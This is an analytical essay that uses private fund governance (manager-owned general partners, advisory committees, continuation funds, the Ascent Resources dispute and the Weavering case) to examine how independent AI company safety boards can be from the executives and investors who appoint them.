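# Boards chosen by the people they oversee: what private fund governance shows about AI safety boards

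## How a board can depend on the people it oversees

A board of directors supervises an organisation's managers on behalf of someone else, usually its owners. Sometimes the managers, or an owner allied with them, decide who joins the board and who stays. The board then depends on the people it is supposed to check. Lawyers and investors have argued about this for decades, mostly over companies with one dominant shareholder and over private investment funds, where the firm that manages the money usually owns the legal entity that acts for the investors. The same issue now arises at companies that develop advanced AI. Several have set up boards, trusts or committees to restrain the company on safety grounds, and some of these bodies have members chosen by the executives or investors they are meant to restrain.

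### A fund, its manager and its investors

In a hypothetical fund, a pension scheme, a university and a few other institutions put $200 million into a partnership. They are its limited partners (LPs), so they can lose no more than they put in and have little say in how the money is invested. A general partner (GP) controls the partnership and signs on its behalf. The GP is a shell company with no other business, owned by the investment manager, the firm that set up the fund and picks its investments. The manager charges the customary "two and twenty", which is about 2% of the fund each year (here $4 million) and about 20% of any profit.

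Now the manager wants to sell the fund a warehouse company that the manager already owns. An outside buyer would pay $40 million, but the manager asks for $50 million. The GP has to accept or refuse on the fund's behalf, and the people who run the GP want the sale. If they accept, the manager gains an extra $10 million. Its share of the fund's profit falls by at most $2 million, so it comes out at least $8 million ahead (ignoring any money of its own in the fund), and the investors lose the same amount. The profit share is supposed to give the manager a reason to care about the investors' returns, but here it is far too small to outweigh the gain from the sale.

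Real funds are mostly set up this way. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rulemaking document, *Private Fund Advisers; Documentation of Registered Investment Adviser Compliance Reviews*, the manager or its affiliated general partner can usually act for the fund without anyone else's consent. The manager's side also drafts the governing documents, charges the fees and tells investors how the fund is performing. Managers held $26.6 trillion in private funds in 2022, up from $9.8 trillion in 2012. American institutions usually invest in hedge funds through a partnership that has no board of directors, according to *Factors Behind Different Structures Used for Hedge Fund Investments and Potential Reforms*, a guide for those institutions by the law firm Reinhart.

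*The Alignment of Interests between the General and the Limited Partner* (Steindli, 2013) explains that investors mostly don't step in themselves because, in most jurisdictions, a limited partner who interferes in management loses limited liability. The partnership agreement may run for 10 to 15 years and can't be changed without the general partner's consent. Many funds have an advisory committee of investor representatives to look at conflicts of interest, but the general partner still runs the fund.

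The warehouse is made up, but *Recent SEC Settlement Underscores Continued Enforcement Focus on Management Fee Practices* (Dean, Mulligan and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller, real case of the same thing. A private equity manager collected fees from the companies its funds owned, and the partnership agreements required it to deduct those fees from what the funds paid it. Its contracts with the companies let it postpone collection and charge them 8% interest. In the meantime, the funds paid the higher management fee. When the companies paid, the manager credited the funds with the postponed fees but kept the interest. The SEC likened this to interest-free loans from the funds to the manager. Over $500,000 was at stake, and most of the investors had never received the contracts that allowed the postponement.

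People disagree about how much protection investors need. The SEC justified its new rules in 2023 by citing a lack of transparency, conflicts of interest, and weak mechanisms for disclosure, consent and oversight, according to Davis Polk's *SEC adopts new rules and amendments that increase private fund adviser regulation*. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing in the SEC's *Uprooted* that new managers competing for investors' money would check practices that investors dislike, and that the agency should ask whether its existing rules keep such managers out. A federal appeals court then vacated the rules, effective June 5, 2024, as the SEC later reported. Competition is a serious answer where investors can see what a manager is doing, but a weaker one in the fee case, because investors can't move their money over a practice they have never heard of.

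### What a company board does, and whom a safety board protects

Unlike these partnerships, companies normally have a board. The directors set strategy, oversee risk and can replace senior executives. In an ordinary American company, the shareholders elect them. The directors owe the shareholders fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty), which shareholders try to enforce by voting and suing, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter (2025).

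Board elections help investors only if they have enough votes to decide the outcome. If thousands of investors hold the shares, a director who wants to stay has some reason to keep them satisfied. But if one person or family holds most of the votes, the director answers to that controller, and the other investors can neither elect nor remove anyone. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, give the example of Google in 2012. The company planned to issue non-voting shares so that it could raise money without reducing the founders' control, and a special committee of independent directors negotiated and approved the plan. These directors were independent in the sense that they had no ties to the founders or the company apart from their seats, but the founders could still decide whether they kept those seats.

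An AI safety board should protect people outside the company as well as its owners. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) focuses mainly on harm to large groups of people, especially threats to life, and much less on the company's own losses. Shareholder votes are a poor way to protect the people at risk, because most of them hold no shares. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, tried to insulate their boards from shareholder pressure for roughly that reason.

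A company can also adopt a legal form that gives its directors the wider job. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public benefit. But under the Delaware statute, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out.

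Most developers have gone less far than this, at least on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety policies that AI companies publish. Most contained no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. (A company may of course have arrangements that it leaves out of its published policy.)

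### Six features of an overseer

A board's independence consists of at least six separate properties, and an arrangement can be strong on one and very weak on another.

1. Who appoints the overseer. The company's directors may pick the members of a safety board, or a separate formation committee may. After that the sitting members can choose their own successors, which Schuett and colleagues think makes for more independence, since otherwise the company can steer the board over time.
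2. Who can remove it. Dismissal is the crude way. A controller can also wait for the term to end and nominate someone else. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never for the substance of a decision. The power to disband the whole body belongs under this heading too.
3. Who pays it. This covers fees, and also whatever else the paymaster has to give. Controlling shareholders often appoint their nominally independent directors to senior jobs and to other boards, as Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, note.
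4. What it can block. Some overseers can veto a decision, some can delay it, and many can only advise. A contract can make an outside board's rulings binding, but the worst the company then faces for ignoring one is a claim for breach of contract.
5. What it is told. Most directors work part-time and rely on management for their information, and fund investors rely on the manager for theirs.
6. Who can enforce its duties. If an overseer does nothing, somebody needs the standing to complain in court. When a GP hands the investment decisions to a separate manager under a service contract, Steindli observes, the investors may have no action against that manager at all.

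Board members can be free to protest a company's decision without having any say in it beforehand. The directors of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, appointed an outside AI ethics board of eleven. Members got $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and there were two official meetings a year. The pay was modest, so they had little to lose by protesting. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven resigned in protest.

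### What it costs a director to object

The link between appointment and behaviour runs through the director's prospects of staying. Bebchuk and Hamdani make the argument in words; it is easy to put as an inequality. A director objects to something the controller wants only if

V > p × S

where V is the value the director places on objecting, p is the added chance that objecting will cost the director the seat, and S is what the seat is worth. V takes in conscience, professional pride, fear of a lawsuit and a good name with other investors. S takes in future fees, standing, and any other posts the controller might hand out.

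To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the GP in the warehouse deal had a board, with a director who earned $60,000 a year and expected to serve five more years. S would be $300,000, without discounting. If objecting to the sale raised the chance of losing the seat by 40 percentage points (p), the expected cost of objecting would be 0.4 × $300,000, or $120,000. The director would give up only $50,000 for a clear conscience and a good reputation, and so would stay quiet. With the same conscience and pay, the director would speak up if p were below one in six. If the investors could veto a dismissal and p dropped to 5%, objecting would cost only $15,000.

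This calculation leaves out the $10 million overpayment. The director would silently approve a deal ten times worse, unless the size of the loss weighed on their conscience or made a lawsuit or scandal more likely. A company might offer higher pay to attract better directors, but this also gives them more to lose by objecting.

A controller can influence directors without threatening them. Some controllers have made explicit threats, but Bebchuk and Hamdani point out that a well-advised one will give some other reason for dropping a troublesome director, and directors know it. Gratitude towards the person who gave them the seat also discourages them from objecting. Bebchuk and Hamdani acknowledge that directors care about more than re-election. Integrity and a sense of duty matter too, and a director with enough of either will object whatever the realistic consequences. But they argue that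 the law shouldn't rely on those qualities alone.

The main reply is that reputation keeps directors honest. Lawrence Hamermesh, Jack Jacobs and Leo Strine, three prominent Delaware corporate lawyers, have argued this for conflicts short of a buyout of the minority shareholders. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that big investors pay least attention to those smaller conflicts, and that in a controlled company the controller's opinion decides re-election. In the inequality, reputation increases V, but often not by much. For buyouts, Strine himself once compared the controller to an 800-pound gorilla and the independent directors to little chimpanzees. Delaware law now makes the same distinction between buyouts and other conflicts. Since March 2025, approval by independent directors has been enough for courts to defer to a controller's conflicted deals, except for buyouts of the minority, which also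 need a vote of the minority shareholders.

The inequality explains why a director who has spotted a bad deal might keep quiet, but not what would make a director look for one. Bebchuk and Kastiel call for directors to have no incentive to favour the controller and some positive incentive to protect the other shareholders. Taking away the controller's power to remove directors achieves only the first, so a director whom nobody can remove may still not look for bad deals.

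### The argument from funds to AI companies

Someone who thinks fund experience supports independent appointment for AI safety boards needs something like the following.

1. Where an investment manager owns the general partner, the people who decide conflicts of interest for the fund depend on the manager for their positions.
2. That dependence costs investors money, over and above what contracts, courts and competition between managers prevent.
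3. An overseer whom the manager neither appoints nor can remove would prevent a good part of the loss, without doing as much harm of its own.
4. At some AI developers, the people who are meant to restrain the company on safety depend in the same way on its executives or investors.
5. The dependence does its damage by the same route there, despite the differences between a fund and an AI company.
6. So someone other than those executives and investors should appoint the overseers and control their removal.

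Even if manager-owned GPs cost investors money, independent overseers might not do better, because they could be ignorant, idle or obstructive. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, raise the concern about obstruction at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies raise billions from investors who want a profit, then let self-appointed people decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity's benefit. Fried and Reiter think this creates a conflict that may prove unmanageable.

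The argument depends most on the step from funds to AI companies. Fund investors are a known group with a common interest in money, so they are the natural choice if someone other than the manager should appoint the overseer. The public that an AI safety board protects has no membership list and no vote, so requiring the board to be "independent of the company" doesn't settle who should appoint it. Pressure on the board may also come from people who had no part in choosing it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies the chief threat to an AI company's mission as employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits, who can threaten to leave or to withhold what the company needs.

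## Private funds: general partners owned by the manager, and investor advisory committees

### The general partner's powers

The manager drafts a fund's partnership agreement, and investors negotiate from that draft. The agreement lets the general partner (GP) buy and sell investments, borrow money and hire the manager, so the same people usually act for both parties to the management contract. Investors mostly accept this because they are paying for those people's skill, but they don't want a stranger running the GP. The Institutional Limited Partners Association, a trade body for fund investors, has drafted a model agreement for buyout funds (ILPA 2020). Under it, a change of control occurs if the fund's key people lose control of the GP and the manager, and the GP must report any such transfer promptly.

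The GP's freedom depends on the wording of the fund agreement. Many agreements let the GP settle certain matters in its "sole discretion", which drafters often define as a right to consider only its own interests. Delaware, the legal home of many American funds, also lets the parties eliminate the GP's fiduciary duties altogether, according to *Building a Defensible Process* (2026), a guide for managers by the law firm Mayer Brown. The parties can't remove the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, but it only stops the GP from getting around the contract in bad faith and doesn't oblige it to put the investors first.

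Under the federal Investment Advisers Act, the manager owes its client a duty of care and loyalty that no contract can remove. The client can agree to a conflict of interest only after full and fair disclosure. But investors can't sue for damages over a breach. Mayer Brown notes a limited provision for voiding a contract, and otherwise enforcement falls to the SEC. So the fund agreement can remove the duties investors could enforce in court, leaving them to rely mostly on the SEC.

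In *Principles 3.0*, a statement of preferred terms, ILPA (2019) asks GPs to state the standard of care they owe and not to disclaim fiduciary duty. Its model agreement also lists conduct for which a GP is not protected from liability, including bad faith, gross negligence and any breach of the agreement. Managers often get terms more favourable to them than these. In *Opting Out of Court?*, Kastiel and Nili (2025) studied a private collection of fund agreements and found that terms favouring GPs had become more common as the industry grew.

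Investors can also try to remove the GP. Removal for cause typically takes a majority or two-thirds of investors, counted by the money they committed, and "cause" often means fraud or gross negligence that a court has confirmed. A ten-year fund may be nearly over by the time the court rules. Removal without cause typically takes 75% or more, and some agreements don't allow it. In its model, ILPA suggests 75% even for the milder step of ending the period in which the fund can call on investors' money for new deals.

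In the $200 million fund from the warehouse example, at a 75% threshold, investors with a little over $50 million can keep the GP in place just by not replying. Those who want to remove it also have to organise the vote and find someone else to run the fund's investments, while the manager can replace the people who run the GP whenever it likes.

### The advisory committee

A fund's limited partner advisory committee (LPAC) saves the manager from polling every investor on each conflict. Kastiel and Nili note that the GP selects the committee's members from among the investors' representatives. The GP's choice of members is less of a problem than it would be with a paid director, because members normally work for a pension fund, an insurer or some other investor, which pays their salary and loses money if the fund overpays. The manager can't dismiss them from those jobs, but it can leave a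 difficult investor off the committee.

The agreement determines which conflicts reach the committee. These are usually sales between the fund and the manager, or between two of the manager's funds. In ILPA's model the committee also approves any change of auditor and can agree to extend the investment period by a year. The *Principles* add a periodic review of fees, expenses and the manager's share of profits. But members can rule only on what they are shown, and in the postponed-fee case most investors had never received the contracts. An agreement can also approve a type of conflict years in advance, before anyone knows the price or the buyer. ILPA tells managers not to do this.

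Once the committee consents, the contract usually treats the conflict as settled for all investors, including those without a seat. Debevoise's *Same Asset, New Vehicle, Old Duties* (2026) compares this to company law, where an informed vote by a majority of the disinterested shareholders can cleanse a conflicted deal. A committee has far fewer voters, and an unhappy investor can still challenge its consent. The investor might argue that the approval didn't meet the contract's terms because the manager withheld information or pressured members. If the agreement leaves fiduciary duties in place, the investor might also ask a Delaware court to examine whether the process and the price were fair. Few investors have sued, so there is little case law on either argument.

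Committee members owe the other investors very little. Limited partners have no fiduciary duty to the fund by default, and ILPA advises against giving committee members one. Its model agreement also protects members and the institutions they represent from liability. Without such protection, a pension fund, which already owes duties to its pensioners, might refuse a seat because of the risk of lawsuits from the other investors. But this arrangement leaves members free to vote in their own institution's interest, even when that harms the other investors.

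Those interests can diverge when an institution has money in several of the manager's funds. Suppose a pension scheme owns 5% of a fund that is selling a company and 20% of the fund that is buying it, and the same manager runs both. If the price is $10 million too low, the scheme loses $500,000 as a seller and gains $2 million as a buyer, before fees. Its representative on the selling fund's committee serves the pensioners well by voting for the sale, but the selling fund's other investors lose money if they have no stake in the buying fund.

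Some institutions also have affiliates that buy fund assets second-hand, and Mayer Brown warns that such an affiliate may bid in a sale that the institution's own representative has to approve. A more ordinary pressure is the wish to stay on good terms with the manager. The committee seat itself is worth little to the person who holds it. But if the institution might lose its place in the manager's next fund by objecting, then S in the inequality V > p × S also includes the value of that place, which may be large if the manager is successful.

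### How a continuation fund works

A buyout fund usually lasts about ten years. A manager that hasn't sold a company by then, or expects it to keep growing, can set up a new fund to buy it from the old one. The new fund is called a continuation fund, or continuation vehicle. Manager-arranged sales of existing fund assets totaled $115 billion in 2025, and continuation vehicles made up 89% of them, according to ILPA's *Updated CV Guidance and Open Public Comment Webcast Materials* (2026). Mayer Brown puts continuation vehicles at about 19% of all private equity asset sales in the first half of that year. Managers once used them mainly for companies they had failed to sell, but now often use them for their best ones.

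The manager chooses the company to be sold to the new fund and hires a financial adviser to find outside investors. One of these investors usually leads and negotiates the price with the manager. The advisory committee votes on the manager's conflict of interest. Each investor in the old fund then chooses whether to sell for cash or roll over into the new fund. The manager runs the company throughout. When the deal closes, the manager takes whatever share of profit the old fund owes it and begins to earn fees from the new fund.

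The manager has a duty to get a high price for the old fund's investors, but it may earn more itself from a low one. Suppose the old fund paid $100 million for a company that is now worth $80 million. If an outsider buys it at that price, the manager earns no carried interest, which is its 20% share of the profit. If a continuation fund buys it for $80 million and later sells it for $120 million, the new fund makes $40 million and the manager takes $8 million of that. Had the old fund kept the company until that sale, it would have made $20 million and the manager would have taken $4 million at most. Each $10 million off the price the continuation fund pays adds $2 million to the manager's share, and the manager gains more if it puts its own money into the new fund.

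A manager whose old fund is well in profit has less reason to underprice. An extra $10 million on the price then brings the manager $2 million of carried interest straight away, which is about what the manager gives up later. The manager still has a conflict, because the deal brings new fees and more years to earn them. Mayer Brown adds that a bidder may promise money for the manager's next flagship fund, which does nothing for the investors who are selling.

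Defenders of these deals point out that outside buyers test the price and that nobody has to sell. An investor who thinks the price is too low can roll over and share in the later gain. Rolling over works best if the terms stay the same. In the example, an investor with a tenth of the company would end up with $11.6 million if the old fund kept it, but $11.2 million after rolling over at $80 million, because the manager's profit share now starts from a lower base. ILPA's *Continuation Funds* (2023) asks that rolling investors be no worse off than before. ILPA also wants the committee to vote on the conflict even where the contract doesn't require a vote, as Clifford Chance's *ILPA Releases Continuation Fund Guidance* (2023) explains. Investors have mixed opinions. In a survey ILPA presented in 2026, 17% saw continuation vehicles as a growing source of misalignment.

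### The Ascent Resources dispute

Fights over these deals rarely become public, but one did in late 2025. Energy & Minerals Group (EMG), a Houston private equity firm, ran two funds with a stake in Ascent Resources, a large gas producer in Ohio. EMG wanted to sell about 30% of Ascent to a continuation fund that it would also run, at a price that valued the whole company at $5.5 billion. The Abu Dhabi Investment Council (ADIC), a sovereign wealth fund that had invested with EMG in 2011 and 2014, asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to stop the sale.

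Proskauer's *Delaware Chancery Litigation Highlights Considerations for GP-Led Secondaries* (2025) sets out ADIC's version of events. EMG told the advisory committee about the plan on October 23 and called a vote for October 30. Several members objected to the rush, and EMG didn't grant a request for members to meet without it. Most members declined to vote, so the proposal failed. According to Mayer Brown, ADIC alleged that members had about 20 minutes for questions and that only three of the 43 voted in favour. EMG then approached members one at a time. About two weeks later, without another meeting, it told investors the deal had approval. ADIC doubted EMG had the votes, and said one member had withdrawn its consent after learning more.

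ADIC also alleged that EMG told the committee Ascent had no prospect of a stock market listing or a merger, while telling prospective buyers they could expect a listing. According to the complaint, quoted in CIO's *Abu Dhabi Sovereign Fund Sues Manager Over Planned Asset Sale*, EMG would want a low price because it was putting more of its own money into the new fund and stood to earn little or no carried interest if an outsider bought the stake now. These are the same two conditions that make underpricing profitable in the example above.

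EMG had taken the steps that lawyers normally recommend. *Emergency Challenge to Continuation Fund Deal Lands in Delaware Court* (Landa, Ahern and colleagues) lists a competitive process under a financial adviser, committee approval, an outside opinion that the price was fair, and a choice for investors between cash and rolling over their stakes. ADIC answered that the fairness opinion rested on inaccurate assumptions from EMG. It also complained that the choice was worth less than it seemed, because EMG had capped how much investors could roll over and had offered no way to stay in on the old terms.

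On December 4 EMG agreed to hold off until an arbitrator had decided, because the partnership agreement required private arbitration of disputes. The arbitrator ruled for EMG on February 27, 2026, and rejected all the fiduciary claims. This account of the ruling comes from Cole Schotz, the law firm that represented the winning side. The firm doesn't name its client, but the deal it describes matches this one. It says that the process was robust, that EMG disclosed all the material terms before the vote, and that the sale didn't disadvantage existing investors. The parties then dropped the court case for good, and Energy & Minerals Group (2026) announced on March 25 that the continuation fund had closed with $1.5 billion.

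Outsiders disagreed about the price. The *Financial Times* reported that Ascent was probably worth more than $7 billion, and that other energy investors thought it overvalued, according to IFN Investor's *Abu Dhabi sovereign fund sues US PE firm*. In December, the investment firm Kimmeridge offered $6 billion for the company, on condition that Ascent give it 60 days of exclusive talks (Reuters, *US investor group Kimmeridge offers $6 billion for gas driller Ascent Resources*, 2025). On a 30% stake, the gap between that offer and EMG's valuation is about $150 million. But a conditional offer may not lead to a sale, and an arbitrator who had evidence from both sides found no breach.

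The case is therefore poor evidence that EMG underpaid anyone, but it does show how much a manager controls in such a sale. Even a manager that behaves well picks the adviser, decides who may bid and sets the timetable. Other investors can learn little from the result, because the arbitrator's reasons have stayed private. Fasken's *Continuation Vehicles in Private Equity* (2026) warned in January that EMG's counterarguments and any award might never become public.

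In July 2026, an English court reached the opposite result in a different dispute and published a 294-page judgment. 3VB's *Commercial Court Judgment on Private Equity Continuation Fund Dispute* (2026) reports that the judge found the transfer of a Lebanese fund's portfolio to a continuation fund void under Lebanese law and in breach of fiduciary duty. One of the original fund's cornerstone investors had set up the buyer. Giving investors more power wouldn't by itself protect the smaller ones from such a deal.

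### Why investors seldom sue

ADIC was unusual in going to court. Kastiel and Nili collected lawsuits from the past 40 years against the top 50 private equity firms and 50 smaller ones, and found that investors had brought only 4% of them. Everyone they interviewed agreed that investors rarely sue a GP except over something as extreme as fraud.

The contracts explain part of this, because they require arbitration, limit what investors can find out, and give the GP wide indemnities, which can leave investors helping to pay for the GP's defence. A lawsuit also takes money and staff time, and it may reveal that an institution's employees asked too few questions before investing, so those employees may prefer to let the matter drop. Kastiel and Nili put most weight on the relationship with the manager, since an investor known as a troublemaker may not get into the next fund. ADIC belongs to a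 group with about $300 billion, and could probably bear that risk better than most investors.

Investors mostly rely on private pressure instead of the courts. They complain to the manager, share information through the advisory committee, or report a problem to the SEC. Their main threat is to stay out of the next fund. Funds have a limited life, so a manager that wants to stay in business has to go back to investors for money every few years, and those it has treated badly can refuse.

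This gives the manager an inequality of its own. It will pass up an improper gain only if

G < q × F

where G is the gain, F is what the next fund is worth to the manager, and q is the added chance that taking the gain will cost it that fund. The warehouse sale brought the manager at least $8 million. If the next fund were worth $20 million after costs, the manager would hold back only if q were above 40%.

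q × F may be large enough for a young firm that investors watch closely. It is close to zero when investors can't see the practice, as with the postponed fees, and small for a firm that doesn't expect to raise another fund. EMG hadn't raised one since 2019, according to Axios' *Lawsuit highlights private equity's CV conflict* (2025). Continuation funds may weaken the discipline further, since they let a manager earn fees from a company for up to six more years without finding investors for a whole new portfolio.

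Popular managers have less reason to fear losing an investor. Five firms raised a quarter of all the money that went into private equity between mid-2017 and mid-2022, and investors compete for places in their funds. If one pension scheme leaves, another will take its place. In a weak market, managers restrain themselves because they need investors to return for the next fund, but in a strong one, investors can end up keeping quiet to secure a place in it. Smaller investors are worse off in both markets because they have less information and less bargaining power.

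None of this measures how much investors lose. The 4% figure could reflect investors and managers settling disputes sensibly in private, or investors putting up with bad treatment, and Kastiel and Nili describe some of both. Since an investor with a good claim may never bring it, a lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that managers behave well.

### The SEC's rules and ILPA's guidance

The SEC's 2023 rules would have required some of these protections. Managers would have had to send investors quarterly statements, observe limits on certain conflicted practices, and obtain a fairness or valuation opinion before selling an asset to a continuation fund. An appeals court vacated the rules in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC* because it found that the SEC had exceeded its powers, and it didn't decide whether the rules were good policy. The court found that one of the two provisions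 the SEC relied on protects retail customers and has nothing to do with private funds, and that the other requires a closer connection to fraud than the SEC had shown.

The rules would have let the manager keep owning the GP. For continuation funds, they would have required the kind of opinion that EMG obtained anyway, and ADIC's complaint was about the assumptions EMG had supplied for it. Even an unbiased outside expert can miss a bad price when relying on the manager's numbers.

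The general ban on fraud still applies, and the SEC's examiners listed manager-led sales among their priorities for 2025. Private equity advisers that file the agency's Form PF must report each such sale within 60 days of the end of the quarter. In April 2026 the SEC proposed to drop that requirement.

ILPA has meanwhile written more detailed standards, publishing a disclosure template in January 2026 and draft guidance in June. Under the draft, committee members would deliberate without the GP present and see the terms of every final bid, with the bidders' names removed. They would also have access to independent advisers paid for by the fund. The manager would have to explain why a continuation fund is better than the alternatives. Deane and Robinson (2026), in *CFA Institute, ILPA Aligned on Need for Safeguards on Continuation Funds*, back the draft on behalf of a professional body for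 investment analysts. In *Continuation Funds Draft Guidance Feedback* (2026), ILPA promised a final version later in the year.

Several of these proposals answer complaints that ADIC made about the October meeting. They give the committee better information and improve how it deliberates, but leave the manager in charge of the sale. Mayer Brown argues that a disciplined process has to replace the independence of a third-party sale. The guidance has no legal force, but Mayer Brown expects advisory committees to judge managers by it. ADIC had relied on ILPA's earlier guidance as evidence of industry standards, but the arbitrator ruled for EMG.

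## Weavering and the hired directors of offshore hedge funds

Unlike the partnerships described so far, offshore hedge funds usually have a board of directors. Managers set these funds up as companies, mainly for foreign and tax-exempt American investors, and company law in places such as the Cayman Islands requires directors. Offshore companies held nearly 70% of hedge fund assets when Clifford, Ellis and Gerken studied them in *Hedge Fund Boards and the Market for Independent Directors* (2017). Cayman law requires a fund to have at least two directors, and both may work for the manager.

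The manager of an offshore hedge fund usually chooses its directors. A typical fund issues two kinds of share. Investors buy participating shares, which give them part of the fund's gains and the right to redeem (cash in) on set dates, but usually no vote. The manager or an affiliate holds a few management shares, which carry the power to appoint directors, as Clifford, Ellis and Gerken explain in *Hedge Fund Boards*, an earlier draft of their study. Management shares are worth almost nothing apart from that power. Investors without a vote can't remove directors either.

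The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund had 100 management shares of $1 each. A trustee company held all of them for the M.P. Number One Trust, according to the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal's *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015). So $100 of shares gave control of the board of a fund that reported net assets of $723 million in September 2008, most of which didn't exist.

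### Magnus Peterson's fund

Magnus Peterson ran Weavering Capital (UK), a London investment manager, and launched the fund in August 2003. He listed it on the Irish Stock Exchange, which required at least two independent directors. He chose his younger brother, Stefan Peterson, and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, a retired banker of about 79. Both qualified as independent because the exchange's test covered a director's job but not family ties. In 2006 Stefan became head of a Swedish affiliate of his brother's business, which seems to have disqualified him even under that test. The fund's offering document never mentioned the new job.

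Both directors were qualified for the work. Stefan Peterson had a doctorate in economics and had worked as a credit analyst, and Ekstrom had run a large bank's trust department. Neither took a fee. The trial judge, Andrew Jones, described how they did the work in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (Grand Court of the Cayman Islands, 2011).

The directors met about four times a year in Gothenburg, when Magnus was visiting, and never asked anyone else to attend. Magnus wrote the minutes from a template. In every set but one, the sixth paragraph recorded that the manager had kept within the fund's investment limits. Early one afternoon in June 2005, the directors received the annual accounts and a letter of assurance for the auditors to rely on. They signed both and faxed them back by the evening without asking any questions. In 2007 they signed contracts that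 made a company of their own the fund's manager on paper, which the judge called a sham. In December 2008 Ekstrom signed minutes of two meetings that had never happened.

Meanwhile Magnus was hiding trading losses with fictitious interest rate swaps. In such a swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. The fund was supposedly paying the moving rate, so its swaps gained value on paper when rates fell. From 2005 the fund recorded thirty swaps, all with Weavering Capital Fund, a British Virgin Islands company that had almost no money. Ekstrom was also a director of that company, and Stefan had been one until 2006. Both thought it was dormant. The reported value of the swaps rose from $15.9 million at the end of 2005 to $626.6 million at the end of 2008.

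The fund's own rules allowed such swaps only with major banks and capped exposure to any one counterparty at 20% of gross assets. From mid-2006 the swaps generally made up more than 70% of the fund's reported net value. The directors could have found this out, because their quarterly reports listed the swaps. Stefan had never asked to see the monthly accounts, which he admitted in court would have shown him profitable swaps closing for no payment.

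Outside professionals failed as well. PNC, the Dublin firm that kept the fund's books, knew who the counterparty was. Ernst & Young gave the accounts clean opinions from 2004 to 2007, and the judge inferred that its auditors had come across the name too. PNC first gave the directors the name on the last page of a quarterly report they received on November 6, 2008. Ekstrom testified that he read the first page and the list of shareholders and glanced at the rest.

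By then Lehman Brothers had collapsed and investors wanted their money back. Between late November and the following February the fund paid out $141.6 million to departing investors, at prices calculated as if the swaps were real. At realistic prices they would have received at least $111 million less. The investors who stayed bore that loss, and the fund went into liquidation in March 2009.

In August 2011 Jones gave judgment for $111 million against each director. To keep their claim simple, the liquidators had counted losses only from November 2008, though there was evidence that careful directors would have discovered the problem by June 2006. Jones concluded, with hindsight, that Magnus had appointed relatives to meet the legal minimum without having to tolerate a real board.

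### "Wilful neglect or default"

The directors' defence relied on a clause in the fund's articles that freed them from liability to the fund for any loss that didn't arise from their own "wilful neglect or default". Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers, describes such clauses as common. Under the definition an English judge gave in a 1925 case, directors lose the protection if they knowingly and intentionally breach their duty, or if they are reckless, meaning they don't care whether they breach it. Carelessness alone isn't enough, however gross, and Jones said the clause was there to protect directors who do their "incompetent best".

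A director who overlooks the counterparty's name in the November report is negligent but protected, while one who notices it, realises what it means and says nothing is liable. The Weavering directors fell somewhere between these cases because they hardly read the report at all. Jones reasoned that their neglect must have been deliberate, because they admitted knowing they had a duty to supervise and had made no serious attempt to do so for almost six years. Their lawyer objected that people with nothing to gain don't knowingly risk their reputations for that long.

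On appeal, the directors argued that they had trusted the manager, PNC and Ernst & Young in good faith, and that nobody dealing with the fund had expected more of them. The Court of Appeal reversed the award in February 2015. It found that the directors had been negligent but had believed they were complying with their duties, so the clause protected them (Conventus Law, 2015).

The Cayman Islands Court of Appeal reversed the judgment against the directors but did not approve of their conduct. It followed an English ruling that directors who delegate a task must still supervise it, and Ogier's *Weavering Litigation* (2015) calls the decision the leading Cayman authority on fund directors' supervisory duties. Cayman fund directors therefore have a duty to supervise, but under the usual clause they owe the fund no damages if they do it badly in good faith.

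This weakens one reason a director might speak up. In the inequality V > p × S, fear of a lawsuit is part of V, the value a director places on objecting. A director who finds a fraud and keeps quiet still has reason to fear a lawsuit, but one who never looks, and sincerely thinks that is good enough, has much less. So the clause gives a director who doesn't want to quarrel with the manager some reason not to look too closely.

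The case also fits the inequality badly in one respect, because these directors took no fees, so S, the value of the seat, was close to zero in money. Jones thought they simply wanted to keep Magnus happy. A rule about directors' pay would not have caught the problem, and the exchange's definition of independence did not catch it either.

There is a decent argument for protecting directors, because few competent people would take the job if one careless quarter could ruin them. Their fees typically ran from $10,000 to $15,000 a year, according to *The Board of Directors in Hedge Fund Governance* (Szilagyi and Wong, 2012). At the higher figure, $111 million is 7,400 years' pay. After the reversal, a lawyer quoted in Katten's *Neil Robson Quoted in HFMWeek Article* still expected funds to reconsider whether they could appoint directors with such broad protection.

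Even without the clause, a lawsuit would usually come too late. Directors owe their duties to the fund, not to individual investors, and they decide whether the fund sues while it is operating. The claimant is therefore normally the liquidator of a fund that has already failed. Bloomberg Law's *What Cayman Court Decision Means for Future of Hedge Fund Governance* (2012) adds that the Weavering liquidators sued partly to reach the directors' insurance.

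### What a hired board can do

On paper, these boards have wide powers. Weavering's contract with its manager let the directors give instructions that overrode the manager's authority. A fund's directors typically approve its accounts, how it values its assets, its auditor and any side letters, which give particular investors special terms. They can also suspend withdrawals by investors.

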